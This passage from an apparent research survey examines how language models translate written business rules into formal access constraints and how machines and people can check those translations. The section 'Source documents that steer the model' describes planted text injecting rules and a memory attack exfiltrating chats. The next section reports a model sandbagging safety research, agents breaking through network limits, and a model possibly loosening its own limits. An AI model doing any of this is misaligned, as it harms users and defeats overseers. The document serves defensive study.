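The same request can produce a different constraint if the prompt changes, as the Georgetown researchers found with benefit rules. In *Uncertainty Signals for Network Intent Translation*, Alsamarneh and Alhussein (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to turn requests into commands for a network switch. The model wrote exactly the expected command 20% of the time from the request alone, and 67% of the time when the prompt also contained the general form of the command. That form contains much of the answer, so the difference shows how much the right format helps more than how sensitive the model is to small changes in wording.

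Yang and colleagues rewrote the requirements of programming tasks to make them ambiguous, changing only the wording, and generated five programs from each version. On one set of tasks, the share of GPT-4's program pairs that behaved differently in tests rose from 14% for the original requirements to 28% for the ambiguous ones. Prompt sensitivity is therefore a measured cause of distortion, but GPT-4 is more than three years old and newer models are probably more consistent, so the size of the effect in today's best models is uncertain.

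A wrong translation is easier to miss when its form is valid, though the valid form doesn't cause the error. Alsamarneh and Alhussein give two valid switch commands that differ by one character. The one ending in `mac-limit 10` lets ten devices use a port, while the one ending in `mac-limit 1` lets only one. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (2025) describes how a request to let developers read "project files" could become access to every resource whose name starts with "project-". That rule would load without an error and might expose files that nobody meant to include.

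Hall and Eiers tested whether errors in requirements show up as contradictions. They rewrote each of the 64 hemodialysis requirements to contain a plausible safety defect, such as a changed limit or the wrong response to an alarm condition, and translated the altered versions. One defect reversed what the machine should do when the dialysis fluid gets too cold, but none of the 64 made the requirements contradict one another.

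Some errors come from combining fields that are each valid alone. *An Intent Translation Framework for Internet of Things* (Gu, Jeong and Shim, 2026), a working draft, lists this as a separate type of failure, alongside broken syntax, a wrong choice within the format, and wrong values or units. Its example is a policy that names one type of object and then sets a target that only makes sense for another. In the shop, a rule might combine the correct $200 limit with the customer's monthly total, which is a valid field, when the manager set the limit per order.

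### Source documents that steer the model

A language model receives the shop's handbook, the manager's instruction and a customer's complaint as one stream of text, so it may treat a line in the complaint as a policy. If the complaint contains the line "Customers with a gold account are exempt from the 90-day limit," a clerk translating the shop's rules would know that customers don't set them.

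Tools that draft rules from past activity, as AWS Greenlight does, are exposed to attacks through hidden text because records of an agent's work can include text that customers wrote. Such an attack usually affects the task the agent is working on. If the hidden text gets into a constraint, it affects every later customer, and the gateway will enforce it as reliably as any other rule.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a similarly persistent attack. The attacker used a web page or document to plant instructions in the memory of ChatGPT's Mac app, which stores what the system has learned about the user. From then on, the app sent the user's conversations to the attacker's server. The attack changed stored memories rather than a policy, so it demonstrates the mechanism but doesn't show how often it would work on a translator.

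Under the paper's rule, only an authorized person may establish a policy, and outside content may never expand permissions. Labeling the complaint as data in the prompt isn't enough, because that still relies on the model to treat it as data. The shop can keep customers' text out of the material the model translates, and it can require every permission to cite a sentence from a document the manager approved. The citation must come from the document itself, because a model that has accepted a planted rule might also cite the wrong source for it.

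### A model that drafts its own limits

The shop may use the same model to write the refund constraints and to run the agent they restrict. People also write rules for themselves, but others can see who they are and what they stand to gain. Nobody can yet judge a model's aims as confidently. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that one of its models had done poorer work on some safety research without disclosing it, but the tests did not cover policy translation.

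A model might write loose limits only because it favors rules that make tasks easier to finish, without any wish for freedom. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recounts an incident in which OpenAI's agents, running in internal tests with some safeguards turned off, used a shared software service to get around network restrictions. They broke into systems at the AI company Hugging Face while pursuing their assigned tasks, and no outside attacker directed them. These agents defeated a limit that others had set, so the incident gives no direct evidence on whether a model would weaken a limit while writing it.

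One faulty constraint can't show whether a model loosened a rule on purpose, because a condition dropped deliberately looks the same as one lost by accident. To test for this, researchers could ask a model to translate the same rules for itself, for an unrelated model and for a human employee, and count how often each version allows too much. If the model favored its own freedom, the version for itwould be looser than the other two. Until someone runs such a test, this risk is a conjecture, but the shop can easily reduce it by using a different company's model as the translator.

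### The same mistake in many policies

Recurring errors are more dangerous when many organizations use the same translator. Suppose 100 shops each face a 5% chance that their translation drops the fraud clause. If 100 clerks work independently, about five shops will have the fault, and the chance of more than 15 is below one in ten thousand. If all the shops instead use one model that drops the clause either everywhere or nowhere, the expected number of faulty shops is still five, but there is a 5% chance that all 100 have the fault. In that case, anyone who finds the fault in one shop can exploit it in the other 99.

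Real shops word their instructions differently, so the truth lies between these extremes, but the evidence suggests that errors tend to repeat. *Know Your Limits* found that errors fell into a few recurring patterns instead of occurring at random. In Habib and colleagues' results, at least ten of the 31 errors came from similar phrases about showing or giving someone something. When the researchers ran their system three times on 234 sentences with the same settings, the number of exact matches varied by at most two. Stable output makes testing easier, but it also means that a misreading is likely to recur.

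People mistranslate too, as most of the bankruptcy teams did, and clerks trained from the same faulty manual will repeat its errors. The best argument for using a model is that repeating and testing its work is quick and easy. A model can start afresh each time it translates a rule, whereas a clerk remembers earlier attempts. Habib and colleagues' system translated all 714 sentences in about 20 minutes.

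A small amount of testing can quickly improve a model's translation. *Think Before You Act* (2026) describes model-written code that checks an airline agent's actions against the policy. The first version flagged 11.3% of correct actions as violations. The researchers ran the code on logs of earlier tasks, showed the model up to 16 of the flagged actions, and had it revise the code once. On new tasks, the revised version flagged 1.4% of correct actions.

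Model-written rules can compete with a specialist's once a program has fixed or removed the defective ones. Yu and colleagues compared their small model's rules, repaired in this way, with 16 rules written by hand. The model's rules did not lead to significantly worse results, and in one comparison the agent completed significantly more tasks with them. The test was too small to show that the two sets were equally good.

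Repeated errors are also easier to correct once somebody finds one. If a model reads "in a month" as a calendar month in one shop's policy, the shop's software supplier can search all the other policies for the same phrase and correct them together. If 100 clerks had translated the policies, somebody would have to find each mistake separately. The supplier can only do this search if it has recorded which model drafted each rule and which words the model was translating.

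## Checking a translation by machine

No algorithm can establish that a formal specification matches what its author meant. Lahiri (2024) explains in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* that a program can compare two formal texts, such as a piece of code and its specification, but people express intent only informally. A machine can reliably check a constraint against something else formal, but this answers a narrower question than whether the constraint matches the instruction. A language model can compare the constraint with the instruction directly, but its answer may be wrong.

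### Why nobody can test mutual entailment directly

A perfect translation would meet the standard of mutual entailment from *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, under which the text and the policy agree on every decision. A program can easily compute the policy's decisions, but it often can't check them against the text, because the text allows several readings.

The paper divides this difficulty into three open problems. Grounding means specifying which facts the policy can refer to and what each one means, which the text rarely does. The shop's manager did some of this by deciding whose faults count as "ours". Checkability concerns whether restricting the format of the text and the policy could let a model judge whether they agree reliably enough to depend on. Synthesis means building translators with a guaranteed limit on how far the policy can diverge from the text. No translator described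 so far has such a limit, so the available checks can find errors but can't certify that none remain.

### Structural checks

The simplest checks test how the constraints fit together, without using the text. Text2NGAC, the earlier system by Habib and colleagues, ran five of these checks on each finished permission graph. Every sentence had to appear in the graph, every link had to join the right kinds of node, and every duty needed an event and a response. No rule could appear twice or both allow and deny the same access.

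To find out what these checks miss, the researchers planted 120 errors in correct graphs. Each error gave access to more than the sentence allowed, such as a patient's whole record instead of just the medical identifier. The five checks caught 11 of the 120 (9.2%). These errors were hard to catch because a permission for the whole record is as well formed as one for the identifier. The checks would catch far more duplicated or contradictory rules, but the defects that Hall and Eiers planted in the dialysis requirements showed that a mistranslation need not produce either.

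Structural checks can still find some serious mistakes. Palumbo and colleagues suggest searching for contradictions and redundant rules, and checking under what conditions the policy would block a sensitive action. In the earlier example, the translator tried to add the missing exception for the shop's own faults as a separate line allowing refunds up to $200. A redundancy check would show that this line permits nothing beyond what the general $200 line already permits, which should make the translator ask why it has no effect. AWS Greenlight's search for conflicts and gaps is also a structural check. Such analyses sometimes can't reach an answer for recursive Datalog policies.

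### Back-translation

Back-translation checks a rule against the source text. In the system by Habib and colleagues, a fixed template turns each finished rule into a plain English sentence. A language model acting as judge receives this sentence, the source sentence and the two sentences before it in the source. The judge decides whether the source states the rule and whether the rule's resource is the same as the source's, broader, narrower or different. It also gives a one-line reason.

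The judge can't detect a permission that the translation left out, because there is no rule for it to check. Five fixed checks that use no model cover some of these cases. One flags any sentence containing a word such as "may" or "must" if the sentence's translation contains no permission or requirement.

The whole check took about three minutes on the system's own translations of 714 sentences and flagged 75 of them (10.5%) for a person to review. Of those 75, 26 (about one in three) were mistranslated, 24 had a minor problem, and 25 were correct. The check missed 5 of the 31 mistranslated sentences, or about one in 128 of the 639 it didn't flag.

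If the reviewer corrects every error in the flagged sentences, the error rate falls from 4.3% to 0.7%. The table shows the effect on whole policies, again assuming that errors are independent.

| Sentences in the policy | Chance of no error before the check | Chance of no error after it |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 77% | 96% |
| 20 | 42% | 87% |
| 50 | 11% | 70% |

These figures leave out minor problems, such as names that are too general, and 109 of the 133 sentences with a minor problem went unflagged.

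The check was also much better at some errors than at others, as the paper's counts of errors and misses show.

| Error | Sentences | Found |
|---|---|---|
| A permission or duty became a containment | 18 | 17 |
| A duty got the wrong trigger | 7 | 7 |
| A condition disappeared | 4 | 1 |
| The rule named the wrong object | 1 | 0 |
| The source sentence was empty | 1 | 1 |

The judge probably misses dropped conditions because it is asked whether the sentence states the translated rule. A sentence that lets students register until a deadline does, in a loose sense, state that students can register. Four cases are too few to estimate reliably how often this happens, but the weakness matters to the shop because its rules depend on conditions such as the 90 days and the cause of the fault.

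The high score for containments also includes ten disputed cases that came from a fixed check for phrases such as "is presented with". Without these cases, the whole check found about 16 of 21 errors, or 76% instead of 84%.

The judge did better on planted errors. It found 109 of the 120 overly broad permissions that had mostly escaped the structural checks, and wrongly flagged only 2.3% of 610 correct permissions. The test also included five other kinds of planted error, such as a wrong actor or a permission turned into a prohibition. The judge found 94.6% of all 650 planted errors, ranging from 86.7% of wrong actions to 100% of reversed permissions. It also flagged 15 of 58 supposedly correct duties, though many of those flags seem to have exposed real mistakes in the graphs. But none of the six kinds was a dropped condition, so the 94.6% doesn't cover the error that the check most often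 missed in real translations.

### Clause tracing and replay

Palumbo and colleagues built a pipeline that adds several checks to back-translation. It first splits the policy into numbered requirements, each with a single condition for allowing, denying or changing an action. Every Datalog rule has to cite the requirement it came from, so a program can find requirements with no rule and rules with no requirement. In the shop example, a program could find that requirement 5 had no rule, but not that the rule for requirement 3 counted from the wrong date.

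Their back-translation is "source-blind". A model receives only the Datalog rule and its requirement number, and describes the rule in ordinary language. The pipeline then compares the description with the requirement. A model that had already seen the requirement might read the intended meaning into an ambiguous rule.

The pipeline also compares the rules' assumptions with records of the agent at work. A rule may match its requirement and still never apply, because it looks for a field that the tools don't return or confuses messages from the customer with messages from another program. Such a rule causes no error message, so nobody would notice the problem until the rule failed to block something.

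The last check replays recorded decisions. The researchers let the agent work without enforcement and marked every point where their monitor would have had to allow or block an action. At each point, a language model read the written policy and the conversation so far and gave a verdict. The pipeline revised the rules until they matched the model's verdict at every point except where that verdict turned out to be wrong.

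The researchers ran the pipeline five times on an airline's policy, using ten tasks to build each translation and three others to test it. Every translation agreed with the model on all the recorded decisions. On the new tasks, agents constrained by these translations succeeded in 67% to 100% of trials, averaging 89%. Agents constrained by a handwritten policy succeeded in all 15 trials. Five translations from an earlier version of the pipeline averaged 85%, and the lowest rate was 53%.

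Seven of the eight failures in the main test involved one task, in which the customer was entitled to cancel a flight. Under the airline's policy, the reason for canceling matters only if the customer relies on travel insurance, one of several ways to qualify. The faulty translations required an accepted reason for every cancellation, or required the customer's latest message to confirm it, so they blocked a customer who qualified in another way.

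The replay missed this because the recording the researchers examined contained only three attempted cancellations, all of which broke the policy. A rule against all cancellations would have matched the model's verdicts just as well as the correct rule. More recordings might have helped, but only if they included a cancellation the airline should allow.

Palumbo and colleagues also warn that a translation can agree with a model's reading of the policy and still be wrong. They used the same underlying model as translator and judge, so if it misread a condition the same way in both roles, the replay would show no disagreement.

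### Testing a constraint against examples

A better set of examples needs both outcomes that the constraint should accept and outcomes that it should reject. Lahiri turned this idea into a measurement for program specifications. It starts with inputs whose right outputs are known. A specification is correct on these examples if it accepts every right output. A program then alters the outputs, in up to five ways each, and counts how many of the altered ones the specification rejects:

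```
completeness = altered outputs rejected / altered outputs tried
```

A specification that accepts everything is correct on every example but has a completeness of zero. A program verifier tests a specification by trying to prove that it holds for each particular output. The method therefore also works for specifications that can't be run, such as statements about all possible numbers.

Requirement 6 in the shop's list is a simple case. A customer paid $80 by card, so a full refund should put $80 back on that card. The shop could alter this outcome in four ways: $90 to the card, $160 to the card, $80 to a different card, and $80 in store credit. A constraint that only compares the amount with the original payment rejects the first two and accepts the other two, so it scores 0.5. Adding the condition about the means of payment raises the score to 1. Changing the refund to $40 would be a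 bad test, because requirement 6 doesn't forbid a partial refund.

One of Lahiri's examples shows how easily people overlook such gaps. GPT-4 wrote a specification for a program that finds the numbers two lists share. The specification required every number in the result to appear in both lists and allowed no duplicates in the result. Human reviewers labeled it "strong". For the lists 3, 4, 5, 6 and 5, 7, 4, 10, the right result is 4 and 5, but the specification also accepted 4 alone or 5 alone. It scored 0.6 because it didn't require the result to contain all the shared numbers.

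The tool could process 64 of the 153 specifications in the collection, and its scores mostly agreed with the reviewers' labels. It also exposed at least two other "strong" specifications that were too weak. Three more failed because their examples were wrong. In one, somebody had copied the cube of 5 as 25 instead of 125. In the shop's case, a correct constraint will likewise fail on any example taken from a past refund decision that a clerk got wrong.

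Altered outputs test a constraint only against the mistakes that somebody thought to imitate. In the 2026 article, Lahiri says the harder part of the method is making alterations that resemble the errors people and models really make. One way to choose better examples is to generate several candidate programs and look for inputs on which they give different results. TiCoder, a system described in the article, does this and asks the user whether a proposed result is right. In a study with 15 professional developers, it raised the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly from 40% to 84%. The study was small and used benchmark problems, but it shows how useful a few well-chosen questions can be. The separating requests that the shop put to its manager work the same way.

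### Comparing two policies, and what a proof covers

Cedar's containment queries can compare two policies in both directions. They either find a request that the policies treat differently, which the manager can then decide, or prove that the policies give the same decision on every possible request, which testing examples can't do.

A second policy worth comparing is hard to find, because if the shop already had a correct one, it wouldn't need the translation. Researchers can grade translators against expert-written policies, but Lahiri objects that a specification with one small gap would fail a test of equivalence just as one that accepts everything would. Comparing two translations of the same text doesn't require a correct version. It shows where they differ but not which is right, and it can't reveal a misreading they share.

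Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues (2026) compare a formal specification with the code that enforces it in *interwhen*. A language model translates a written policy into a specification in Lean, a language whose proofs a program can check. The model then writes the verifier, the code that will check an agent's actions, and a proof that the verifier matches the specification. Their example is a shop's rule that a refund must go to the original payment method or a gift card. The proof establishes that, for every input, the verifier approves the payment exactly when the specification's condition holds.

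If the model had left the gift card out of the specification, it could have written code with the same omission and proved just as easily that the two match. The proof covers only one of the links between what a company wants and what the program enforces:

| Link | How the researchers checked it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| What the company wants and its written policy | They examined the agent's work on ten practice tasks | Rules were missing or incomplete |
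| The written policy and the specification | A person compared them rule by rule | No mismatch in 20 telecom rules |
| The specification and the verifier | Lean checked the proofs | A match for every possible input |
| The facts of a case and the values the verifier reads | They compared extracted values with the true ones | No errors in 14,587 tool calls or 398 values from customers' messages |

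The written policy for a phone company's agent let it add at most 2 GB of data to a customer's plan, but the tasks required exactly 2 GB. A proof about the written policy could not have revealed this mismatch. Adding the rules found in the practice tasks raised the agent's success rate from 42% to 71%.

Proofs reduce how much a person has to read. In Bhat and colleagues' work, someone had to compare only the short specifications with the policy, not the code. In the full system, the agent succeeded 84% of the time with verifiers that a model wrote and proved in this way, 88% with verifiers that people had validated by hand, and 32% on its own. The telecom verifiers cost about $2 to produce.

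### Several models checking one another

Many of these checks rely on a language model's judgment, and extra judges cost little to run. Enough judges could make human review unnecessary if each caught most of the errors the others missed, which depends on whether their mistakes are independent.

Suppose a translator makes 500 errors in 10,000 rules, and each checking model misses 20% of the errors. If the models' mistakes are independent, three models will together miss 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 of the errors, or 4. But suppose half of what each model misses consists of errors that every model misses, perhaps because they all interpret a phrase in its most common sense. Three models would then miss about 51 errors, 50 of which would remain no matter how many models checked the rules.

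Habib and colleagues ran a small test of this. Their judge was the same model as their translator, so they repeated the check with another company's model as the judge. Combined with the fixed checks, the original judge missed 5 of the 31 errors and the new one missed 7. Both missed 4 of the same errors, so adding the second judge raised the number found from 26 to 27. If the misses were independent, the judges would have shared about one, or about three if we count only the errors that the fixed checks hadn't caught. The numbers are too small to measure the overlap well, but they suggest that using a different model removes only some of the shared mistakes.

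Models also share mistakes when they work from the same material. Maji (2026), in *When Verification Is Not Agreement*, had one model write a formal condition for who may join a clinical trial and another write a program that makes the same decision. A verifier then checked whether the two always agreed. When both models received the same prepared list of facts, the condition and the program agreed at the first attempt on 50 of 52 documents. Any error in the list would have appeared in both versions, so their agreement could not reveal it.

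Agreement was much lower when each model read the original text for itself. With GPT-4.1-mini in both roles, the two versions agreed on 59.3% of documents. A pair of stronger models agreed on only 34.4% and directly contradicted each other on 42.7%.

These figures exaggerate how much models disagree by chance. Maji told one model to read the text literally and the other to work out limits that the text only implied, so some disagreement was part of the design. The models were also small, and newer ones have replaced them. Nobody scored either version against a correct answer, so the experiment measures agreement but not accuracy. Even so, it shows that agreement depends heavily on what the models have in common. On one document, the second model passed the verifier's check by copying in a call to the first model's condition instead of writing its own.

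The evidence therefore doesn't support relying on models alone. Disagreement between models is useful because it shows which sentences a person should check. Agreement is weaker evidence, especially if the models come from the same company or work from the same summary. A different kind of check, such as a solver or a set of examples with the manager's own answers, will probably find more errors than another model.

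### Two checks on the refund rules

Suppose the model translates requirement 3 into this Cedar rule, which counts from the order date instead of the delivery date:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"Refund", resource)
when   { context.days_since_order > 90 }
unless { ["shop", "courier", "manufacturer"].contains(context.fault) };
```

The rule passes the structural checks because the field exists and nothing contradicts it. In a source-blind back-translation, a model that has never seen requirement 3 describes the rule as forbidding the agent from paying a refund more than 90 days after the order, unless the shop, the courier or the manufacturer was at fault. Requirement 3 counts the days from delivery, so the comparison reveals the error.

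The shop then replays its last fifty refund decisions, and the same rule passes. Parcels usually arrive three days after the order, so counting from the order date instead of the delivery date changes the decision only when a customer asks 88, 89 or 90 days after delivery, and none of the fifty did. The shop could have exposed the error by adding a request from its list of questions, for an order placed 95 days ago and delivered 74 days ago, which the faulty rule refuses.

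Back-translation can miss an error that examples would catch. Suppose the manager uses "in a month" in requirement 5 to mean any 30-day period, but the order system has a field called `lost_claims_in_month` that resets to zero on the first of each month. A rule that uses this field translates back as "a third lost-parcel claim from one address in a month", which matches the requirement almost word for word. A second model would probably approve the rule too, since it would read the same field name. But if the three claims fall within 30 days and span two calendar months, the agent would pay the third one without asking. To catch this, the shop needs a test case with claims like these and the manager's decision on them.

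## Checking a translation by people who did not produce it

Every test case needs a right answer, and where the requirements are unclear, only the shop's manager can give it. Independent verification uses human judgment to check the whole translation. People who had no part in producing the constraints read the instruction, decide how particular requests should turn out, and compare their decisions with the results the constraints produce. This takes longer than a machine check, and it can involve reading formal rules, which experiments have found people do poorly.

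### The argument for a second person

Software engineers distinguish verification, which checks whether they built a program correctly, from validation, which checks whether they built the right program. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) points out that nobody can fully automate validation, because it requires the judgment of the people with a stake in the system.

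*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) tested AI reviewers on short Python functions, each with one planted bug. Detection rates ranged from 100% for bugs that left some sign in the code to 0% where a bug broke only an unwritten convention. Four models from three families showed the same range. Each experiment used only five functions, so the exact rates mean little, but it is clear why the reviewers failed. The code looked sound to anyone who didn't know the convention, so a human outsider would have missed those bugs too. Whoever checks a translation should therefore be independent of the translator but know the organization's unwritten conventions.

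Reviewers are also more likely to catch a mistake if they write down what should happen in specific cases before reading the rule. Suppose the translator writes requirement 4, on customers "of three years or more", as `customer_years > 3`. A reviewer who reads the rule first may think it looks about right, but one who has already written that a customer of exactly three years should go to a manager will notice that the rule refuses that customer.

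The evidence that a draft influences its reviewers is mostly indirect. In the original TiCoder study, *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024) asked programmers about a function that finds the smallest number missing from a list, counting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6, the right answer is 0. Everyone who saw 0 as a proposed answer accepted it, but half of those who had to supply an answer wrote 3. The proposal helped in this case, but the researchers warn that people might also have accepted a proposed 3. In another task, everyone rejected a wrong proposal. Only about five people saw each version, too few to tell how often a draft misleads its reviewers.

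Finally, somebody must be accountable for the rule. A customer who gets a wrong refusal needs a person who can explain the rule and has the authority to change it, and a language model can do neither on the shop's behalf. If the translator is also the only person who approved the rule, nobody else has accepted that responsibility. In the bankruptcy experiment, the programmers tested their own tools and none of them noticed the legal errors. But approval by someone else helps little if that person can't tell a good rule from a bad one.

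### How badly people read formal rules

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, asked 62 people to judge rules for a simple game of capture the flag. The rules were in signal temporal logic, a form of temporal logic that can also express time windows and numerical limits. Each participant saw a map and a set of rules for the blue team's moves, and had to decide whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win. To win, a blue player had to bring back the flag without getting too close to the red players, who never moved.

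Participants could answer that the rules were valid, that no plan could satisfy them, or that they allowed a plan that loses. Each person judged 30 cases and earned extra money for right answers. On average, they got 45% right, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing at random among the three answers would have given about 33%, and answering "valid" every time would have given about 50%, because half of the rule sets were valid.

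The participants themselves answered "valid" more often than not, both for valid rules and for rules that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it, although a single losing plan makes the rules invalid. Accepting invalid rules is a more dangerous mistake for a reviewer than rejecting valid ones, because a reviewer's main job is to find what a rule wrongly allows.

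Participants were slightly more confident when they were right, but the difference was too small to be a useful guide to accuracy. The 13 people who knew formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems, were very confident whether they were right or wrong. Familiarity with these methods was only weakly associated with higher scores.

The researchers presented the rules as raw formulas, as decision trees, and as text that replaced the symbols with English words, put each condition on its own line and indented the nested parts. Participants preferred the text, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy. An English version may therefore make reviewers more comfortable without making them more accurate. But this text closely followed the structure of the formula, and a freer paraphrase might work better.

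Siu and colleagues found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed people could interpret rules in temporal logic, but none had tested the claim on anyone except its authors.

In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied what people misunderstand about linear temporal logic. They began after a robotics researcher made a mistake explaining it in a talk, and neither the speaker nor an audience with some knowledge of the subject noticed. They asked students in a logic course, and researchers who had used the logic, to translate short formulas into English and English sentences into formulas.

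| Group | Wrong when putting a formula into English | Wrong when writing a formula |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students from a later year | 24% | 47% |

When reading formulas, half of the first group of students and nine of the 11 later ones missed that "A until B" requires B to happen eventually. The same mistake is possible with the shop's rule "no refund until a manager approves". When writing formulas, the students' most common mistake was leaving out "always". Without it, a formula that forbids refunds above the purchase price might apply only to the first step the agent takes.

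The survey deliberately reused questions that had exposed many misunderstandings in an earlier round, so these error rates are probably higher than for ordinary rules. The more important result is that people made about twice as many errors writing formulas as reading them, so a reviewer who reads a finished rule has the easier job.

Some evidence is more encouraging. In *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), people with no training in logic used an interactive system to ask questions about an agent driving among other cars. They could express their questions in a temporal logic and understand the results, and many said it got easier with practice. But some didn't understand the constraints on the agent's behavior and mostly ignored them, which would be a serious failing in someone reviewing a translation.

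The shop's rules are also simpler than those in the capture-the-flag study. A Cedar rule concerns a single request and has no "until", and a reviewer compares it with a written requirement instead of imagining every possible plan. The 45% therefore doesn't predict how well a manager would read the refund rules. Even so, the result means the shop shouldn't assume that someone who confidently approves a rule has understood it.

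Asking people to rate a rule doesn't test whether they can find its errors. In *SpecSyn* (2026), 17 graduate students trained in a specification language rated how well specifications captured what a program should do, and they gave model-written specifications about the same ratings as the reference versions. The similar ratings could mean that the model's specifications were good, or that the students missed their errors.

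### Approval out of habit

Even reviewers who can read the rules may stop reading them carefully. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had told them to double their output with AI. Over 28 months, the share of code changes that the company labeled as AI-written rose from almost nothing to about 90%. Each reviewer had to handle about twice as many changes. Automated reviewers soon covered more changes than people did, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment.

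Yet developers did not have to undo or repair a larger share of the changes. The silent approvals may have been justified, because the code was good or because automated reviewers had already found the problems. This is evidence against the view that fewer comments always mean worse results. The finding is less reassuring for constraints, because developers undo a change only if somebody notices that it is wrong, and customers may not report these errors. They may shop elsewhere after an unjustified refusal, and they won't complain about an unjustified refund.

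There is also little research on how people reach these decisions. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) found limited evidence on how reviewers go from general concerns about AI-written code to accepting or rejecting it.

When errors are rare, reviewers can easily start approving translations out of habit. The best system tested by Habib and colleagues mistranslated 4.3% of sentences, so a reviewer who approved everything without reading it would be right almost 96% of the time. The shop therefore needs to judge reviewers by the share of faulty rules they find, not by how often they are right overall.

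The number of translations also makes checking difficult. The same system translated 714 sentences in 20 minutes, and a person who spent two minutes checking each one would need about 24 hours. Back-translation can help reviewers choose which sentences to check. At the same speed, checking the 75 sentences it flagged would take two and a half hours. The language model used for back-translation also gives a reason for each flag. In a test with planted errors, 81% of the reasons for correctly flagged errors included both the wrong resource and the right one. Such reasons save time, but they also influence the reviewer's judgment, so a reviewer should decide what the sentence allows before reading the reason.

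These objections are strong reasons not to ask people to read and certify every formal rule, but they don't refute the argument that only people know what the shop wants. It is better to have people mainly decide what should happen in particular cases, and have programs work out what the rules do in those cases.

### Judging cases instead of formulas

The TiCoder study is the best evidence for this approach. Each participant did three programming tasks. In each, they had to find the one correct program among five. A language model had written the four faulty ones. They did one task without help. In another, the tool showed them two proposed results and asked whether each was right. In a third, it showed them two inputs and asked for the results. The tool then removed the programs that contradicted their answers.

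| Help from the tool | Right choice | Reported mental effort (0–100) | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 45 | 328 seconds |
| Judge two proposed results | 84% | 28 | 284 seconds |
| Supply two results | 64% | 30 | 254 seconds |

Both kinds of help significantly reduced reported mental effort. The only statistically significant improvement in accuracy was from 40% to 84%, and the differences in time were not significant. Lahiri's article describes the 15 participants as professional developers, but most were PhD students. The help gave people concrete examples, but it also usually left them with three or four programs instead of five. The shorter list alone doesn't explain the 84%, because a random choice from three programs is right only a third of the time.

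If a participant in the study misjudged a proposed result, the tool removed the correct program, and careful answers afterwards could not bring it back. Fakhoury and colleagues therefore recommend letting people skip a question when they are unsure. In the shop, a clerk who is unsure about a case should be able to pass it to the manager.

Examples don't always help. *STL* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up to the capture-the-flag study, had 55 people judge rules for a similar game. Some had to draw three plans that obeyed the rules and won before answering "valid", or one that obeyed the rules and lost before answering "invalid". Part of this group also had a program that told them whether each plan obeyed the rules. Participants got 65% right overall, and drawing plans made no significant difference, with or without the program.

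The 65% isn't clearly better than the earlier 45% either, because this time there were only two possible answers and guessing would have given 50%. The scoring also put people who used the program at a disadvantage. If they gave up after three failed attempts at a plan, their answer counted as wrong even if it was right.

People used examples differently in the two studies. TiCoder chose examples on which the candidate programs disagreed, and people only had to say which result they wanted. Hurley and colleagues asked people to find the revealing example themselves, using rules they had trouble reading. Three winning plans also don't prove that there is no losing one. My reading of these results would be wrong if people also struggled to judge well-chosen examples of access rules, which neither study tested.

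*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) extends this division of labor. Its method works out a temporal formula by asking a person to label example sequences of events and answer questions in ordinary language, so the person never has to read the formula. The researchers have not yet tested it with human users, who will sometimes mislabel examples.

### Reviewing the refund rules

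Suppose a model has translated the shop's six requirements into constraints, and the shop asks a senior clerk who handles refunds to review the translation. The clerk gets the original instruction, the six requirements and the manager's recorded decisions, but not the constraints.

The clerk starts by writing test cases and the decision each one should produce. The cases should include values on both sides of every limit, at least one case for every exception, and cases in which two requirements apply at once. A language model can suggest more cases, as long as the clerk or the manager decides the answers. The shop runs the cases through the constraints only after those answers are decided.

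| Request | Clerk's decision, written first | Translation's decision |
|---|---|---|
| $200, day 90, new customer | Pay | Pay |
| $150, day 10, after an earlier $100 refund on the order | Ask a manager | Ask a manager |
| $120, day 100, the courier broke the item | Pay | Pay |
| $80, day 95, customer for exactly three years | Ask a manager | Refuse |
| $60, day 120, new customer, altered receipt | Ask a manager | Refuse |

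The fourth case exposes the `customer_years > 3` mistake. The fifth shows that the translation applies the 90-day refusal to suspicious claims, although requirement 5 sends them to a manager however late they are. The clerk found both errors without reading any Cedar. If the clerk had been wrong instead, the manager could have settled the disagreement by looking at the request.

Test cases reveal only errors somebody thought to look for, so a second person should also encode the hardest clauses without seeing the first version. For the shop, these are requirements 3, 4 and 5, because each can change the effect of the others. An engineer at the shop's software supplier could do this in an hour or two.

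The second version will often contain errors too. The researchers in the temporal-logic survey got 28% of their formulas wrong. If their errors were independent, two such people would both be wrong on about 8% of sentences (0.28 × 0.28), and their versions would usually disagree when only one was wrong. But many people in the survey made the same mistakes, such as leaving out "always", so the real share would probably be higher than 8%.

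A person and a model may make a better pair than two people or two models. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) compared specifications from people and models for 164 programming problems, using the candidate from the best-ranked model that had one for each problem. The models' specifications passed a strict test for 59 problems and people's passed for 50, but the two groups often succeeded on different problems. This suggests that a person can catch some errors that models miss, and vice versa, though the comparison doesn't directly measure how often they make the same mistake.

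The shop should compare the two versions' decisions and ignore differences in wording, because people can write the same rule in several ways, as the Australian copyright coders did. With Cedar, a program can search for a request that would be paid under one version but not the other. The manager can then answer a question such as "Should we pay $90 on day 93 if the manufacturer was at fault and the customer has been with us for four years?" without seeing either version.

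The shop can plant errors in copies of the rules to find out how carefully the reviewers work. Suppose it plants 20 and the reviewers find 14 of them, or 70%. If they also find seven real errors, and these are as hard to find as the planted ones, there were probably about ten real errors, so about three remain. The shop must list the planted errors and make sure none gets into the live system. It should also tell the reviewers that it plants errors, because knowing that some rules are wrong gives them a reason to keep looking.

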